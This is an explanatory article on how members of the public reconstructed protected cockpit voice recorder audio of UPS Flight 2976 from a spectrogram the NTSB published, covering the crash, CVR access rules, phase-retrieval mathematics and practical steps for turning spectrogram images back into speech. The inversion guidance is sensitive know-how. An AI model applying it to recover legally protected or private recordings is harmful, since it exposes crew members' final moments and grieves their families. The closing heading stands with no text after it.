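# How cockpit audio from UPS Flight 2976 was reconstructed from a published spectrogram

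## The crash, the investigation file and the published picture

In May 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a spectrogram of sound from the cockpit of UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane that had crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, six months before. A spectrogram is a graph with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness or colour showing the strength of the sound. The NTSB does not release cockpit recordings and had not meant to release this one. Within about two days, members of the public had used the image to compute approximate audio of the flight's last 30 seconds, and some posted the results online. The agency acknowledged on its *Docket Status* page that people had made "approximations of cockpit voice recorder audio" from images it had published. It took its entire public archive of investigation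 files offline while it looked into the problem.

### The crash

The aircraft was an MD-11F, a three-engined wide-body freighter built by McDonnell Douglas. It set off for Honolulu late in the afternoon of 4 November 2025 with three pilots aboard: a captain, a relief officer and a first officer, who was flying. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes an uneventful taxi and takeoff roll up to rotation, when the pilot raises the nose to leave the ground. Airport surveillance video shows the left engine then separating from the wing together with its pylon, the structure that holds the engine in place. The burning engine passed over the fuselage, and a second fire burned on the wing where the pylon had been.

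The aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet above the ground, according to radio altitude data from its flight data recorder, a separate device that logs instrument and engine readings. It cleared the blast fence at the end of the runway, but its left landing gear hit the roof of a UPS warehouse. It then crashed into a storage yard and two other buildings, one of them a petroleum recycling facility. Wreckage stretched for about 3,000 feet.

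The crash killed 15 people: all three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Early NTSB documents give a total of 14 because only 11 people on the ground had died when the agency wrote them. A footnote in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, from January 2026, records that one of the seriously injured died 51 days after the accident. The NTSB's web page for its May 2026 hearing still lists 11 dead on the ground.

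The investigation has mostly concerned broken metal parts, and the sound that led to the spectrogram was a side question. Investigators found fatigue cracks, which grow slowly under repeated load, in the fittings that held the rear of the pylon to the wing. In the January update the NTSB added that the outer ring of a bearing inside those fittings had broken in two, and that fatigue accounted for about 75 per cent of the broken surface. Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of what appears to be the same bearing design, and had judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

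### The recorder and the people who may hear it

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected device that records speech and other sounds in an aircraft cockpit. According to the National Park Service's *flight 93 cockpit voice recorder* page, its microphones usually sit in the overhead panel between the pilots and in their headsets, and they pick up conversation, radio calls, engine noise, the landing gear moving, and clicks and pops. The CVR from Flight 2976 survived the fire, and the NTSB downloaded about 2 hours and 4 minutes of audio from it, including the entire accident flight. The 30 seconds that later circulated online are about 0.4 per cent of that audio.

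Federal law forbids the NTSB to release a cockpit voice recording but allows it to publish a transcript, according to the agency's Freedom of Information Act guide, *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) gives only four people automatic permission to listen: the specialist assigned to the recorder, the directors of two NTSB offices, and the investigator in charge. Staff may not play the recording over a telephone or email its contents, and they need the two directors' approval to take it to another facility.

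The NTSB convenes a small group to make the transcript. It must invite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, each of which usually sends one person. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on the aircraft model, and some members usually know the crew's voices. Surviving pilots from the flight may not take part.

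Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB from 2017 to 2021 and sat in on many of these sessions, described them in an article for Informa Markets. The recorder laboratory has three soundproof listening rooms, and even as chairman Sumwalt could not enter the laboratory without an escort. Before listening, everyone signs a log and a nondisclosure agreement and leaves their phone in a locker outside. Members may take notes only on blue paper issued by the NTSB, and at the end of each day the staff collect, count and destroy the sheets.

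The group listens to the whole recording once through good headphones. The chairman then replays it phrase by phrase, sometimes word by word, and types what the members hear onto screens they can all see, repeating each passage until they agree. In the finished text, one symbol replaces names and another replaces expletives, and a note that the crew held a "non-pertinent conversation" often replaces talk unrelated to the accident. Under the handbook, staff describe noises with the phrase "sound similar to" and should not tie a click or a thump to a particular action unless the noise would be recognisable on its own. The members' job is to establish words and sounds, and they keep interpretation out of the transcript.

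A transcript made this way preserves what the crew said and when, but not how they sounded, which is what the secrecy protects. Sumwalt reasoned that any leaked recording would have to come from one of the few people who had signed the log. That was a fair inference for the audio itself, but the safeguards in the article govern who enters the room and what they carry out of it. They do not cover a graph that the laboratory computes from the recording and prints in a public report.

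### What a docket is for

The docket is the NTSB's public file of factual evidence for one investigation, such as factual reports, photographs and transcripts. The agency opens it well before deciding what caused the accident. Closing the hearing on Flight 2976, the chair of the NTSB (2026), Jennifer Homendy, said that the evidence and the hearing transcript go into the public docket before staff turn to analysis. The probable cause and safety recommendations come only with the final report, which Homendy hoped to have by May 2027.

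Opening the file early lets outsiders check the agency's evidence before they see its conclusions. "We show our work," an NTSB spokesperson told the CNN reporter Skores, in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, adding that the agency had published this type of material for years. A graph of an unexplained sound fits that practice well, because readers can look for the sound themselves and perhaps suggest what made it, rather than having to trust a statement that investigators could not identify it.

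### The ringing sound

Investigators listening to the recording from Flight 2976 noticed a high-pitched ringing. The NTSB placed it mainly at about 6.35 kilohertz (kHz), well above the top note of a piano. It began at 17:13:05.5 local time, shortly after rotation, and continued at varying strength until the recording ended. A second tone, at about 2.1 kHz, accompanied it. The investigators could not identify either tone.

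The timing gave them a reason to investigate the ringing. The flight data recorder showed normal engine readings until about 17:13:11, when the left engine's readings became unreliable, and the recorder's data end at about 17:13:30. If the two recorders' clocks agree, the ringing started five or six seconds before the first sign of trouble in the engine data. The ringing may have been a symptom of the failure, or it may have come from unrelated cockpit equipment, and the only way to find out is to identify the source.

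The recording also contained a bell. At a briefing in the week of the crash, NTSB member Todd Inman said that a persistent bell began about 37 seconds after the crew called for takeoff thrust and continued for 25 seconds, until the recording ended (CBS News, *Bell sounded in cockpit as UPS cargo plane crashed after takeoff*). The ringing also lasted about 25 seconds, if the audio stopped when the flight data did, but matching times are weak evidence that the bell and the ringing were the same sound. Inman spoke of the bell as some type of alarm, and investigators can check an alarm against the aircraft's warning systems. Six months later, they had still not explained the ringing.

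A spectrogram helps investigators analyze cockpit audio because it separates a mixture of sounds by frequency. A listener may hear ringing amid the engine noise, alarms and speech but be unable to tell its exact pitch or when it started. On a spectrogram, a steady tone appears as a horizontal line, so an investigator can read its frequency off one axis and its starting time off the other.

The NTSB has long used such measurements. The handbook has a section on sound spectrum studies, separate from those on transcription, and Sumwalt gives two cases in the Informa Markets article. After an Atlas Air Boeing 767 crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators used sound analysis to confirm that a click on the CVR was consistent with the go-around switch, which pilots use to abandon a landing. In 2008, a Learjet 60 with no flight data recorder ran off a runway in South Carolina. Investigators worked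 out its engine speed from the sound spectrum and estimated its acceleration and ground speed from the intervals between the noises its tyres made on the grooved runway.

Investigators usually identify a noise on a cockpit recording by operating the equipment that might have made it on an aircraft of the same type, recording the result and checking whether the frequencies match. For Flight 2976, engineers recorded various cockpit sounds on another MD-11 and compared their spectrograms with the one from the accident, according to Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF*. UPS had agreed in November 2025 to provide an aircraft of the same configuration for comparative inspection, according to AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*, but it is not clear whether the engineers made their recordings on that aircraft.

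They found no match. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that investigators had still not identified the source at the end of May 2026, after the hearing. So the graph went into the public file with the source still unidentified.

### The published PDF

The NTSB held its hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026. According to the NTSB's *2026 UPS Hearing Agenda* (2026), the first day covered how UPS, Boeing and the FAA report and act on defects found in maintenance, and the second covered the design rules for engine pylons. No agenda item concerned the cockpit sound.

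The docket that accompanied the hearing held thousands of pages of reports by Skores's count, and 2,000 by Jalopnik's. It also included video of the engine separating, the CVR transcript and a PDF of the spectrogram analysis. The agency released the PDF on 19 May, according to Claburn (2026) in *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*.

The picture was a still image inside a PDF, with no sound file attached. Few details about it are on record, so the time it covered has to be inferred from the audio people reconstructed from it. The clip that Skores describes contained the last 30 seconds of the flight and some of the NTSB's test recordings from the other aircraft. The published material must therefore have shown both the accident audio and at least part of the comparison audio. That may be why Claburn writes of a single image and Michigan Public of several.

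The graph's frequency range also has to be inferred. If the graph showed the ringing it was made to investigate, its frequency axis reached at least 6.35 kHz. Speech is intelligible over traditional telephone lines, which cut it off at about 3.4 kHz, so the graph would also have included the frequencies needed to understand speech. If the sound had been a low rumble, the investigators might have published a much narrower frequency range, with little usable speech in it.

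The only public hint of how much data the image held comes from Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about space and aviation. In a 20 May post quoted by Claburn, he referred to "the megabytes of data encoded in this image". This passing remark is not a reliable measurement, because the size of an image file depends on its compression as well as its detail.

Neither the NTSB's statements nor the news coverage gives the image's dimensions in pixels, the scale that linked colour to loudness, or the settings of the calculation that produced the image. These properties limited how much of the original sound the image could hold. Anyone who downloaded the PDF could measure the pixels and read any labels on the axes. The statements and coverage also do not identify the microphone. A CVR records on several channels, and the same word can be clear on a pilot's headset channel and faint on the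 overhead one, so the choice of channel would have affected how much speech the image contained.

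## What a spectrogram keeps of a sound, and what it leaves out

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. A recording at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples per second. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers that software displays as brightness or colour. How much speech anyone could recover from the NTSB's graph depended first on the calculation that turns samples into this grid. The NTSB's settings are not public, so the examples below use invented signals and typical settings.

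### From samples to a picture

The software first cuts the recording into short frames. These usually last 10 to 30 milliseconds, according to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, a survey of spectrogram variants by McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026). If each frame has 512 samples (32 milliseconds at 16 kHz) and a new frame starts every 128 samples (8 milliseconds), each frame shares three-quarters of its samples with the next.

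The software multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that rises smoothly from about zero to one and falls back. Without the window, the frame's abrupt edges would show up as frequencies that were never in the sound. One reason the frames overlap is that the window almost erases the samples near the edges. With overlap, a sample at the edge of one frame lies near the middle of another.

A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency the frame contains. For 512 samples at 16 kHz, it tests 257 frequencies, 31.25 Hz apart, from zero to 8,000 Hz. The calculation up to this point is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). In notation close to that of Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, the formula is:

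X(m, n) = Σ s(l) · g(l − na) · e^(−2πi·ml/M), summed over all samples l

Here s(l) is sample number l of the recording, g is the window, a is the step between frames (128 samples in the example), n is the frame number, and M is the number of points in the transform (512). Frequency channel number m lies at m × 31.25 Hz. The last factor, in which i is the square root of −1, represents a wave at that frequency as a point moving round a circle. The formula multiplies the windowed frame by this wave, sample by sample, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the frame contains a strong component at that frequency, and close to zero if it does not.

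Each X(m, n) is a complex number. Its size, called the magnitude, is how strong the frequency is in that frame. Its angle, called the phase, is where the component is in its cycle at that moment. An ordinary spectrogram shows only the magnitude.

Most software converts the magnitude to decibels before choosing a colour. It divides the magnitude by a reference value, takes the base-10 logarithm of the result, and multiplies by 20. A tenfold difference in magnitude is then always 20 decibels, which keeps faint consonants visible beside vowels many times stronger. Anyone who knows the reference value can reverse this conversion exactly, though the colouring that follows can lose detail.

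### Magnitude without phase

A standard inverse calculation can turn a complex STFT, which has both magnitude and phase, back into sound. *From Spikes to Speech* (De Nobel, Briaire and colleagues, 2025), a paper on simulating what people hear through cochlear implants, gives the calculation. The software transforms each frame back into samples, multiplies it by the window again, adds the overlapping frames together and divides by the sum of the squared windows. With suitable windows and enough overlap, this recovers the original recording exactly. The first step needs the phase, so the calculation cannot start from a spectrogram, which keeps only the magnitudes.

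A frame of four samples, with no window, shows how much the phase can matter. The frame 2, 0, 0, 0 is a single click, and its Fourier transform has a magnitude of 2 at every frequency. Moving the click later, as in 0, 0, 2, 0, changes only the phases. The frame 1, 1, 1, −1 also has a magnitude of 2 at every frequency, although its strength is constant and it contains no click. Someone who had only the magnitudes and set every phase to zero would get the first click, whichever of the three frames had produced them.

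### How overlap makes up for the missing phase

Overlapping frames cover the same samples more than once. Thirty seconds of sound at 16 kHz is 480,000 samples. Starting a new frame every 128 samples gives 3,750 frames, if the last few can run past the end of the recording. Each frame has 257 magnitudes, so the spectrogram has about 964,000 numbers, roughly twice the number of samples. Without overlap, there would be about 241,000 magnitudes, or half the number of samples, and many different recordings would have to share the same spectrogram.

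Overlapping frames partly repeat one another, so having more magnitudes than samples does not guarantee that only one sound fits them. But overlap also helps in a more specific way, which is easiest to see with frames of two samples and no window. The transform of each frame has two magnitudes, which are the absolute values of the samples' sum and difference.

In the invented signal 3, 1, 2, 5, the first two samples have a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Four pairs fit those magnitudes: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The last two samples, 2 and 5, also leave four possibilities. If these two pairs are the only frames, any of the first four possibilities can go with any of the last four, so 16 different signals fit the magnitudes.

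A frame added in the middle contains the second and third samples, 1 and 2. Its magnitudes are 3 and 1, and the pairs that fit are 1, 2 and 2, 1, again with either sign. The second sample is in both the first and middle frames. It must be 1 or 3 to fit the first frame and 1 or 2 to fit the middle one, so apart from the sign it is 1. The first sample is then 3 and the third is 2. The third sample is also in the last frame, so the last sample must be 5. Only 3, 1, 2, 5 and its negative, −3, −1, −2, −5, fit all the frames.

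Longer frames leave too many possibilities for a program to list, but the shared samples still rule out most of them. Marafioti and colleagues measured how much overlap helps by removing the phase from the STFTs of speech and music and recovering it with three methods. They varied the redundancy from 2 to 32. They define redundancy as the number of points in the transform divided by the step between frames. (The 512-sample example has a redundancy of 4.) All three methods did better on speech as the redundancy increased, although a fast version of Griffin-Lim, a standard algorithm for estimating phase, gained nothing beyond 8.

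### When the magnitudes determine the sound

Until the early 1980s, the mathematical results on this question were of little use for speech. One required a window longer than the whole recording, and another applied only to a narrow class of signals. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Signal Estimation from Short-time Spectral Magnitude*, Nawab (1982) proved that magnitudes from short windows determine the signal under mild conditions, provided the window is known and the frames overlap sufficiently. Nawab published a paper on the subject with Thomas Quatieri and Jae Lim the following year. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Speech(or Phase) Reconstruction from Magnitude Spectrum*, the speech researcher Mark Hasegawa-Johnson (2005) summarised the paper's condition as an overlap of at least half the window.

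Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi (2015), in *STFT Phase Retrieval*, proved that any overlap at all between neighbouring frames is enough for almost every signal that has no samples equal to zero. Their proof works like the example above. Each frame allows a limited number of solutions, and a sample that two frames share almost always leaves only one. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a signal chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

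The magnitudes cannot determine the overall sign of a recording, since s and −s have identical magnitudes in every frame. This ambiguity is harmless because a listener would not notice if the sign of the whole recording were reversed.

The theorem requires the transform to have at least twice as many points as the frame has samples, which software can arrange by adding zeros to the end of each frame. Many ordinary spectrograms do not meet this condition, such as those that use a 512-point transform on 512-sample frames. Recovery can still work without it, since the two-sample frames above did not meet it either and still gave a single answer.

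Jaganathan and colleagues also describe signals that cannot be recovered from the magnitudes alone. If a silence longer than a frame separates two sounds, no frame contains both, so the magnitudes don't show whether the two sounds have the same sign. The silence has to be a run of exact zeros, which a microphone in the cockpit of an aircraft taking off would not record. Even if it did, reversing the sign of one sound would be about as hard to hear as reversing both.

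*Phase Retrieval* (2019), a survey of uniqueness and stability, gives an explicit method for recovering the signal when a frame starts at every sample. A further Fourier transform of the squared magnitudes gives a product of two parts, one depending only on the signal and the other only on the window. Dividing by the window's part, which must not be zero anywhere, leaves the products of pairs of samples. Once one sample's value is fixed, apart from its phase, the others follow by division.

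The results are more mixed for continuous sound, before a recorder turns it into samples. *Uniqueness of STFT phase retrieval for bandlimited functions* (2020) shows that for real-valued signals with no frequencies above some limit, the magnitudes at all times and frequencies determine everything but the sign. But a spectrogram has values only at certain times and frequencies, and *Non-uniqueness theory in sampled STFT phase retrieval* (2022) constructs different continuous signals with the same magnitudes at every point of such a grid. *On the Injectivity of STFT Phase Retrieval with super-exponential decaying window function* (2025) gives conditions under which a dense enough grid does determine the signal, for certain smooth windows. The discrete theorems are more relevant to a digital recording, which is a finite list of samples.

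All of these theorems assume exact magnitudes. Even if only one signal fits the exact values, a very different signal might fit values that are slightly wrong. *Phasebook* (Aslan, Coene, Dirksen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of open problems in the field, expresses this risk as a bound in which the error in the recovered signal is at most 2α times the error in the measurements. The constant α is large when quite different signals have nearly the same magnitudes, and for most kinds of measurement nobody has worked out an explicit value for it. So the uniqueness theorems make it plausible that someone could recover sound from the NTSB's graph, but they don't establish how good that sound would be.

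### Time against frequency

The length of the frame determines which details of a sound show up clearly. To separate two steady tones, a frame has to last long enough for them to drift out of step, which takes about one second divided by the difference between their frequencies in hertz. A 32-millisecond frame can separate tones about 31 Hz apart at best. In practice the tones must be about twice that far apart, because the window shortens the useful part of the frame. A 5-millisecond frame cannot separate tones less than about 200 Hz apart, but it can place a click to within 5 milliseconds, while the longer frame spreads the click over 32.

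Starting frames more often makes the picture smoother but does not remove this blur. A better-shaped window can reduce it only up to a point. Marafioti and colleagues explain that a bell-shaped curve called the Gaussian has the smallest possible combined spread in time and frequency, and that narrowing it in either one widens it in the other.

Speech needs a compromise in window length because, by the rule of thumb in Nawab's thesis, its character is steady for only about 20 milliseconds at a time. Marafioti and colleagues found that a window of about 35 milliseconds worked well for recovering speech. With much shorter or longer windows, the results were hardly better than with random phases. They give these limits as ratios, which correspond to windows of about 5 and 160 milliseconds.

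The NTSB made its graph to examine a steady ringing. Frames of several hundred milliseconds would have shown the ringing's exact frequency, but they would have blurred the speech and made the image a poor source of words. The agency's engineers may instead have used their software's default settings, which often suit speech reasonably well.

### Where speech appears in the picture

Vowels are the easiest speech sounds to find on a spectrogram. When a person says a vowel, the vocal folds open and close at a regular rate, perhaps 100 times a second in a low voice. This produces a tone at 100 Hz and further tones, called harmonics, at 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on. With frames of about 30 milliseconds, the harmonics appear as a stack of horizontal lines. The spacing between the lines gives the pitch, and the lines rise and fall together as the pitch changes.

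Some lines are much brighter than others because the throat and mouth resonate at certain frequencies, called formants, and strengthen the harmonics nearby. Moving the tongue and lips shifts the formants, which is mainly how one vowel comes to differ from another. In a typical adult voice, the two lowest formants are at roughly 300 and 2,300 Hz for the vowel in "see", and closer to 700 and 1,100 Hz for the vowel in "father". If a speaker sings both vowels on the same note, the lines stay where they are while the bright bands move.

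The consonant "s" appears as a patch of noise, strongest at high frequencies, with no harmonics. For a "t" or a "k", the speaker blocks the air completely and then releases it, which leaves a short gap followed by a narrow vertical burst. The frequencies in the burst and the way the formants bend just after it help distinguish one such consonant from another. The horizontal axis also shows how long each sound and each pause between words lasts, and the brightness shows how strongly each syllable is stressed.

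All of these cues are in the magnitudes, so a person can read speech from a spectrogram without turning it back into sound. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first machines for drawing spectrograms in the 1940s. McLoughlin and colleagues credit Victor Zue and Ron Cole with demonstrating, by around the end of the 1970s, that spectrograms could be used for speech recognition. In experiments from that period, Zue identified most of the speech sounds in unfamiliar sentences by eye, after years of practice. Few people can do this, and it is slow, but it shows that spectrograms contained information about words long before software could extract it.

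### How much speech software can recover

Recent measurements show how much detail a spectrogram needs before software can recover the words. The most useful are in *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026), a study of sensors that listen for people in a building so that the lights and heating can be turned off when it is empty. Chae and Son wanted such a sensor to send as little private information as possible, so they tested what an attacker could learn from several kinds of data it might send instead of audio.

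The most detailed kind was a series of log-mel frames, which are a coarse form of spectrogram. Software adds up the strengths of neighbouring frequencies in bands, then takes the logarithm of each total. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Chae and Son used 64 bands and 100 frames a second. For the less detailed versions, they reduced each second of sound to one short list of numbers. One such list held each band's average and a measure of how much the band varied.

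To recover words, the attacker first trained a neural network to turn the data back into a detailed spectrogram. The Griffin-Lim algorithm then computed sound from the spectrogram, and OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, transcribed it. Chae and Son ran this attack on 200 audiobook recordings and measured the share of the original words that appeared in the transcript in the right order. They ignored extra words because Whisper produced long made-up passages when it could not recognise the speech. In a separate test, they trained another network on labelled recordings of 40 people and tested whether it could identify which of them was speaking. Guessing would have been right 2.5 per cent of the time.

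| Data available to the attacker | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel frames | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| One-second averages and variation | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% |
| The same, with background level subtracted | 128 | 1.0% | 94.2% |
| Output of a network trained to detect sounds | 32 | 0.9% | 76.8% |
| Loudness over time, with no frequencies | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% |

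The recogniser got 94.5 per cent of the words from the original recordings, so going through log-mel frames made little difference to its accuracy. These frames contain only 6,400 numbers a second, compared with 16,000 samples a second in the audio. That is too few to determine the exact waveform, but speech can be intelligible without it. A spectrogram can therefore keep nearly all the words of a clear recording with far less detail than the 512-sample example, which has about 32,000 magnitudes a second, five times as many as the log-mel frames.

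The one-second averages revealed almost none of the words but nearly always identified the speaker. Chae and Son think this is because a person's pitch range and tone of voice stay much the same throughout a sentence, whereas the cues to words change so quickly that averaging removes them. They caution that a better attack might recover words that theirs could not.

Other studies also find that identity is harder to remove than words. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) reports that software can infer a speaker's age, gender and ethnicity from sound even after a filter has masked the speech. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) tests the compact summaries that four widely used sound-recognition networks produce. A simple classifier trained on two seconds of speech from each of five people identified the speaker 43 to 72 per cent of the time, against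 20 per cent by chance. Five people is a very small sample, though a cockpit crew has even fewer.

A study of music gives some idea of what happens between 100 frames a second and one list a second. It found that finer detail in either time or frequency made the original sound easier to recover. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained a generative model to rebuild five-second clips from the summaries that various networks made of them. They then checked whether each rebuilt clip resembled its own original more than any of about 26,000 others. For one network, this happened 9 per cent of the time when they averaged the summary over frequency and 35 per cent when they kept the frequencies separate. For another, using five summaries per clip instead of one raised the figure from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent.

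### Speech in a noisy cockpit

Chae and Son's figure of 94.3 per cent is close to a best case, because the people in their recordings were reading aloud, close to a microphone and with no noticeable background noise. The test set was also weighted towards speakers whom an earlier speech recogniser had transcribed more accurately. Chae and Son did not test speech mixed with room noise, let alone with jet engines and alarms.

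Noise is a particular problem in a spectrogram because each point has only one magnitude for all the sounds combined. If engine noise has a magnitude of 10 at some point and a voice has a magnitude of 1, the two together have a magnitude between 9 and 11, depending on their phases. The voice therefore changes the result by less than 1 decibel. Because the picture does not show the phases, a value of 10.5 might come from a faint voice or from slightly louder engines. Even a perfect reconstruction would return only the original mixture, and a listener would still have to pick out the words.

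A steady ringing hides little of the speech in a spectrogram because it covers only a few rows of the picture, while engine roar spreads across most of the frequencies that speech uses. How much the engines hide also depends on which microphone made the recording, which has not been identified. A voice stands out from the engines far more on a headset channel than on the overhead one.

An average from a set of test recordings would also be a weak guide to any one sentence. *CLEAR* (Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues, 2026) reports how many speech sounds a recogniser got wrong in 100 short recordings after a filter designed to remove speech was applied at the same setting to each. The error rate ranged from 45 to 100 per cent, and averaged 61 per cent for one speaker and 94 per cent for another. A spectrogram could therefore preserve the speech of two people in the same cockpit with very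 different clarity.

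## How a picture is turned back into sound

Turning a spectrogram back into sound, which engineers call spectrogram inversion, takes two stages. First, someone measures the picture to convert each pixel into a magnitude at a known time and frequency. Software then estimates the missing phases and computes a waveform. Measuring the picture requires care more than mathematics, and many of the mistakes come from wrong settings. Estimating the phases is harder, and engineers are still improving on a method from 1984.

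### Reading numbers from the image

The first step is to work out the time and frequency of each pixel from the axes. On a linear scale, two labelled points are enough to calculate every value between them. If the 10-second mark is at pixel column 1,100 and the 20-second mark is at column 2,100, each column covers 10 milliseconds. Frequency can be calculated from the rows in the same way, unless the graph squeezes the high frequencies together, as mel spectrograms do.

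The next step is to convert the colours to decibels. If the figure has a colour bar, a short program can match each pixel to the closest colour on the bar and read off the decibels. If it has none, the colours often show which software drew it. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, the colours in the audio editor Audacity run from black at −100 decibels through purple, magenta and light orange to white for anything above −20. Those in older versions of MATLAB, a program for scientific computing, run from blue through green and yellow to red. Newer versions of MATLAB and the plotting library matplotlib both use blue through green to yellow, in slightly different shades, so it is easy to confuse the two and misread the decibels.

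Converting the picture to greyscale and treating brightness as loudness works only if the colours get steadily brighter as the sound gets louder. The spectrogram images in *AudioVMAF* (Biswas and Mundt, 2023), made so that a tool for video could be used to judge audio quality, do not meet this condition. They divide a range of 70 decibels into 256 steps coloured like a rainbow, and their brightness goes up and down as loudness rises. The rainbow also begins and ends in red, so the quietest and loudest points are almost the same colour.

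Reversing the decibel formula then turns these readings into magnitudes. If nobody knows what level zero decibels stood for, only the overall volume is uncertain, and a listener can adjust that. A wrong guess about the range does more harm. If the colours cover 70 decibels but the person reading them assumes 100, a consonant 35 decibels below the loudest vowel comes out 50 decibels below it and may be too faint to hear.

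The last step is to fit the measurements to the grid of frames and frequencies that the inversion software expects. For example, according to its documentation, Wolfram's inversion function calculates the window length from the number of rows, so 257 rows imply a 512-sample window. If a screenshot of the same spectrogram were 500 pixels high, the function would assume a 998-sample window. Shrinking the screenshot to 257 rows first avoids this error.

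Ready-made scripts also need the right settings. One on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, turns spectrogram images into sound. The user must supply the limits of the original loudness scale if the image file does not contain them. The script defaults to 22,050 samples a second and a step of 256 samples between frames. With these defaults, a picture of 30 seconds of sound with 3,000 columns and a frequency axis ending at 8 kHz would produce about 35 seconds of audio, with every pitch 38 per cent too high. Comparing the result with the axis labels would reveal both errors.

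In *How to reverse spectrogram png into audio*, Ho (2023) asked other users of an audio library how to recover sound from spectrograms saved as 256-by-256-pixel images. One of them, Graham Coleman, replied that a standard function would do it if the image had the spectrogram's dimensions and all the settings matched. Someone with only a published figure has to work out those settings from the figure itself.

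### What the image loses

The number of pixels limits how much detail the picture keeps. If 30 seconds of sound stretch across 3,000 pixels, each column covers 10 milliseconds. That is 100 columns a second, the same rate as the log-mel frames from which Chae and Son recovered 94 per cent of the words. At 300 pixels, each column covers 100 milliseconds, so a "t" whose burst lasts 10 milliseconds shares its column with the vowel beside it and the two blur together.

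Inversion software can interpolate between columns to make more frames, but these add no information. According to Wolfram's documentation, the step between frames must be less than half the window. With columns 100 milliseconds apart, the window would have to be longer than 200 milliseconds, which is ten times as long as speech typically stays steady.

The picture's height also limits its frequency detail. If 500 rows cover 8 kHz, each row spans 16 Hz, narrow enough to show the separate harmonics of a voice. With 80 rows, each spans 100 Hz. The harmonics of a low voice would merge, but the formants would still be visible, so the picture would preserve the words better than the speaker's pitch.

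The limited number of colours causes much less error than the other sources do. Dividing 70 decibels into 256 steps makes each step about 0.27 decibels, so rounding to the nearest step changes a magnitude by at most 1.6 per cent.

A colour scale also cuts off the sound at both ends. Everything below the bottom of the scale has the same colour, so very quiet sounds disappear, and in Audacity's colours everything above −20 decibels is the same white. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) applied a similar cut when training a network to generate spectrograms as images, limiting each frequency to within three standard deviations of its average level. In an informal listening test, the limit made no audible difference once the spectrograms were turned back into sound. During takeoff, engine noise in the cockpit probably keeps most of the picture well above the bottom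 of the scale, so losing the quietest sounds would matter little.

Image compression can do more harm than the colour scale. PNG keeps every pixel exactly. JPEG divides a picture into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks, discards fine detail within each one, and usually stores colour less precisely than brightness. The loss is hard to see in a photograph, but in a spectrogram whose colours stand for loudness, it changes the measurements and blurs each moment into the next. A PDF can contain either kind of image.

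Gridlines and labels can add sounds that weren't in the recording. In Audacity's colours, a white gridline at 1,000 Hz would become a loud, steady whistle, and a black one would silence the speech at that frequency. A vertical white line would become a click. The usual remedy is to replace these pixels with an average of their neighbours. This is a guess, but a harmless one if the line is a pixel or two wide.

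The window used to draw the graph is often unknown, but the thickness of the line left by a steady tone gives a clue to its length, because a longer window produces a thinner line. With a common bell-shaped window (the Hann window), the line for a pure tone is about 125 Hz thick if the window lasts 32 milliseconds and about 13 Hz thick if it lasts 300. A steady ringing works well for this measurement if its pitch stays constant and the graph's rows are fine enough.

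Because of these errors, the grid of numbers will almost certainly not be the exact spectrogram of any sound. Overlapping frames have to be consistent with one another, and small mistakes in reading the picture make them inconsistent. The task is therefore to find a sound whose spectrogram is as close as possible to the picture. According to a teaching notebook from AudioLabs, a research group in Erlangen, Germany, this is the problem Griffin and Lim set out to solve.

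### A machine that needed no phases

In the late 1940s, long before computers could turn spectrograms back into sound, Franklin Cooper and colleagues at Haskins Laboratories, a US speech research institute, built a machine that could, called the Pattern Playback. Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy* pages describe how it worked. A spinning wheel made light flicker at 50 frequencies, from 120 Hz to 6,000 Hz in steps of 120 Hz. The light fell on a spectrogram, with each frequency aimed at its own height in the picture. A photocell collected the light that the picture let through or reflected, and the machine turned the photocell's signal into sound. The picture could be a photograph of a real spectrogram or a pattern painted in white on clear film.

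The machine did not have to estimate phases because its 50 tones ran continuously and the picture controlled only the loudness of each. It could produce no other frequencies, so a tone at 1,025 Hz would have come out as a mixture of 960 and 1,080 Hz, and every voice had a constant pitch of 120 Hz. Cooper still described the resulting speech as "highly intelligible", as quoted in *Pattern Playback from 1950 to 1995* (Slaney, 1995).

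Haskins Laboratories used the machine to find out which features of a spectrogram listeners rely on. Researchers could paint a pattern, leave out one feature and hear whether the word changed. Speech without its original pitch or phases was good enough for this work.

Slaney later ran one of Cooper's painted patterns through a modern inversion program, and the speech came out buzzy. The paint formed solid patches without the fine lines a real voice leaves, and no real sound has a spectrogram like that. When Slaney added lines at multiples of 120 Hz, as the original machine had done, the program produced speech with a clear pitch.

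### How the phases must fit together

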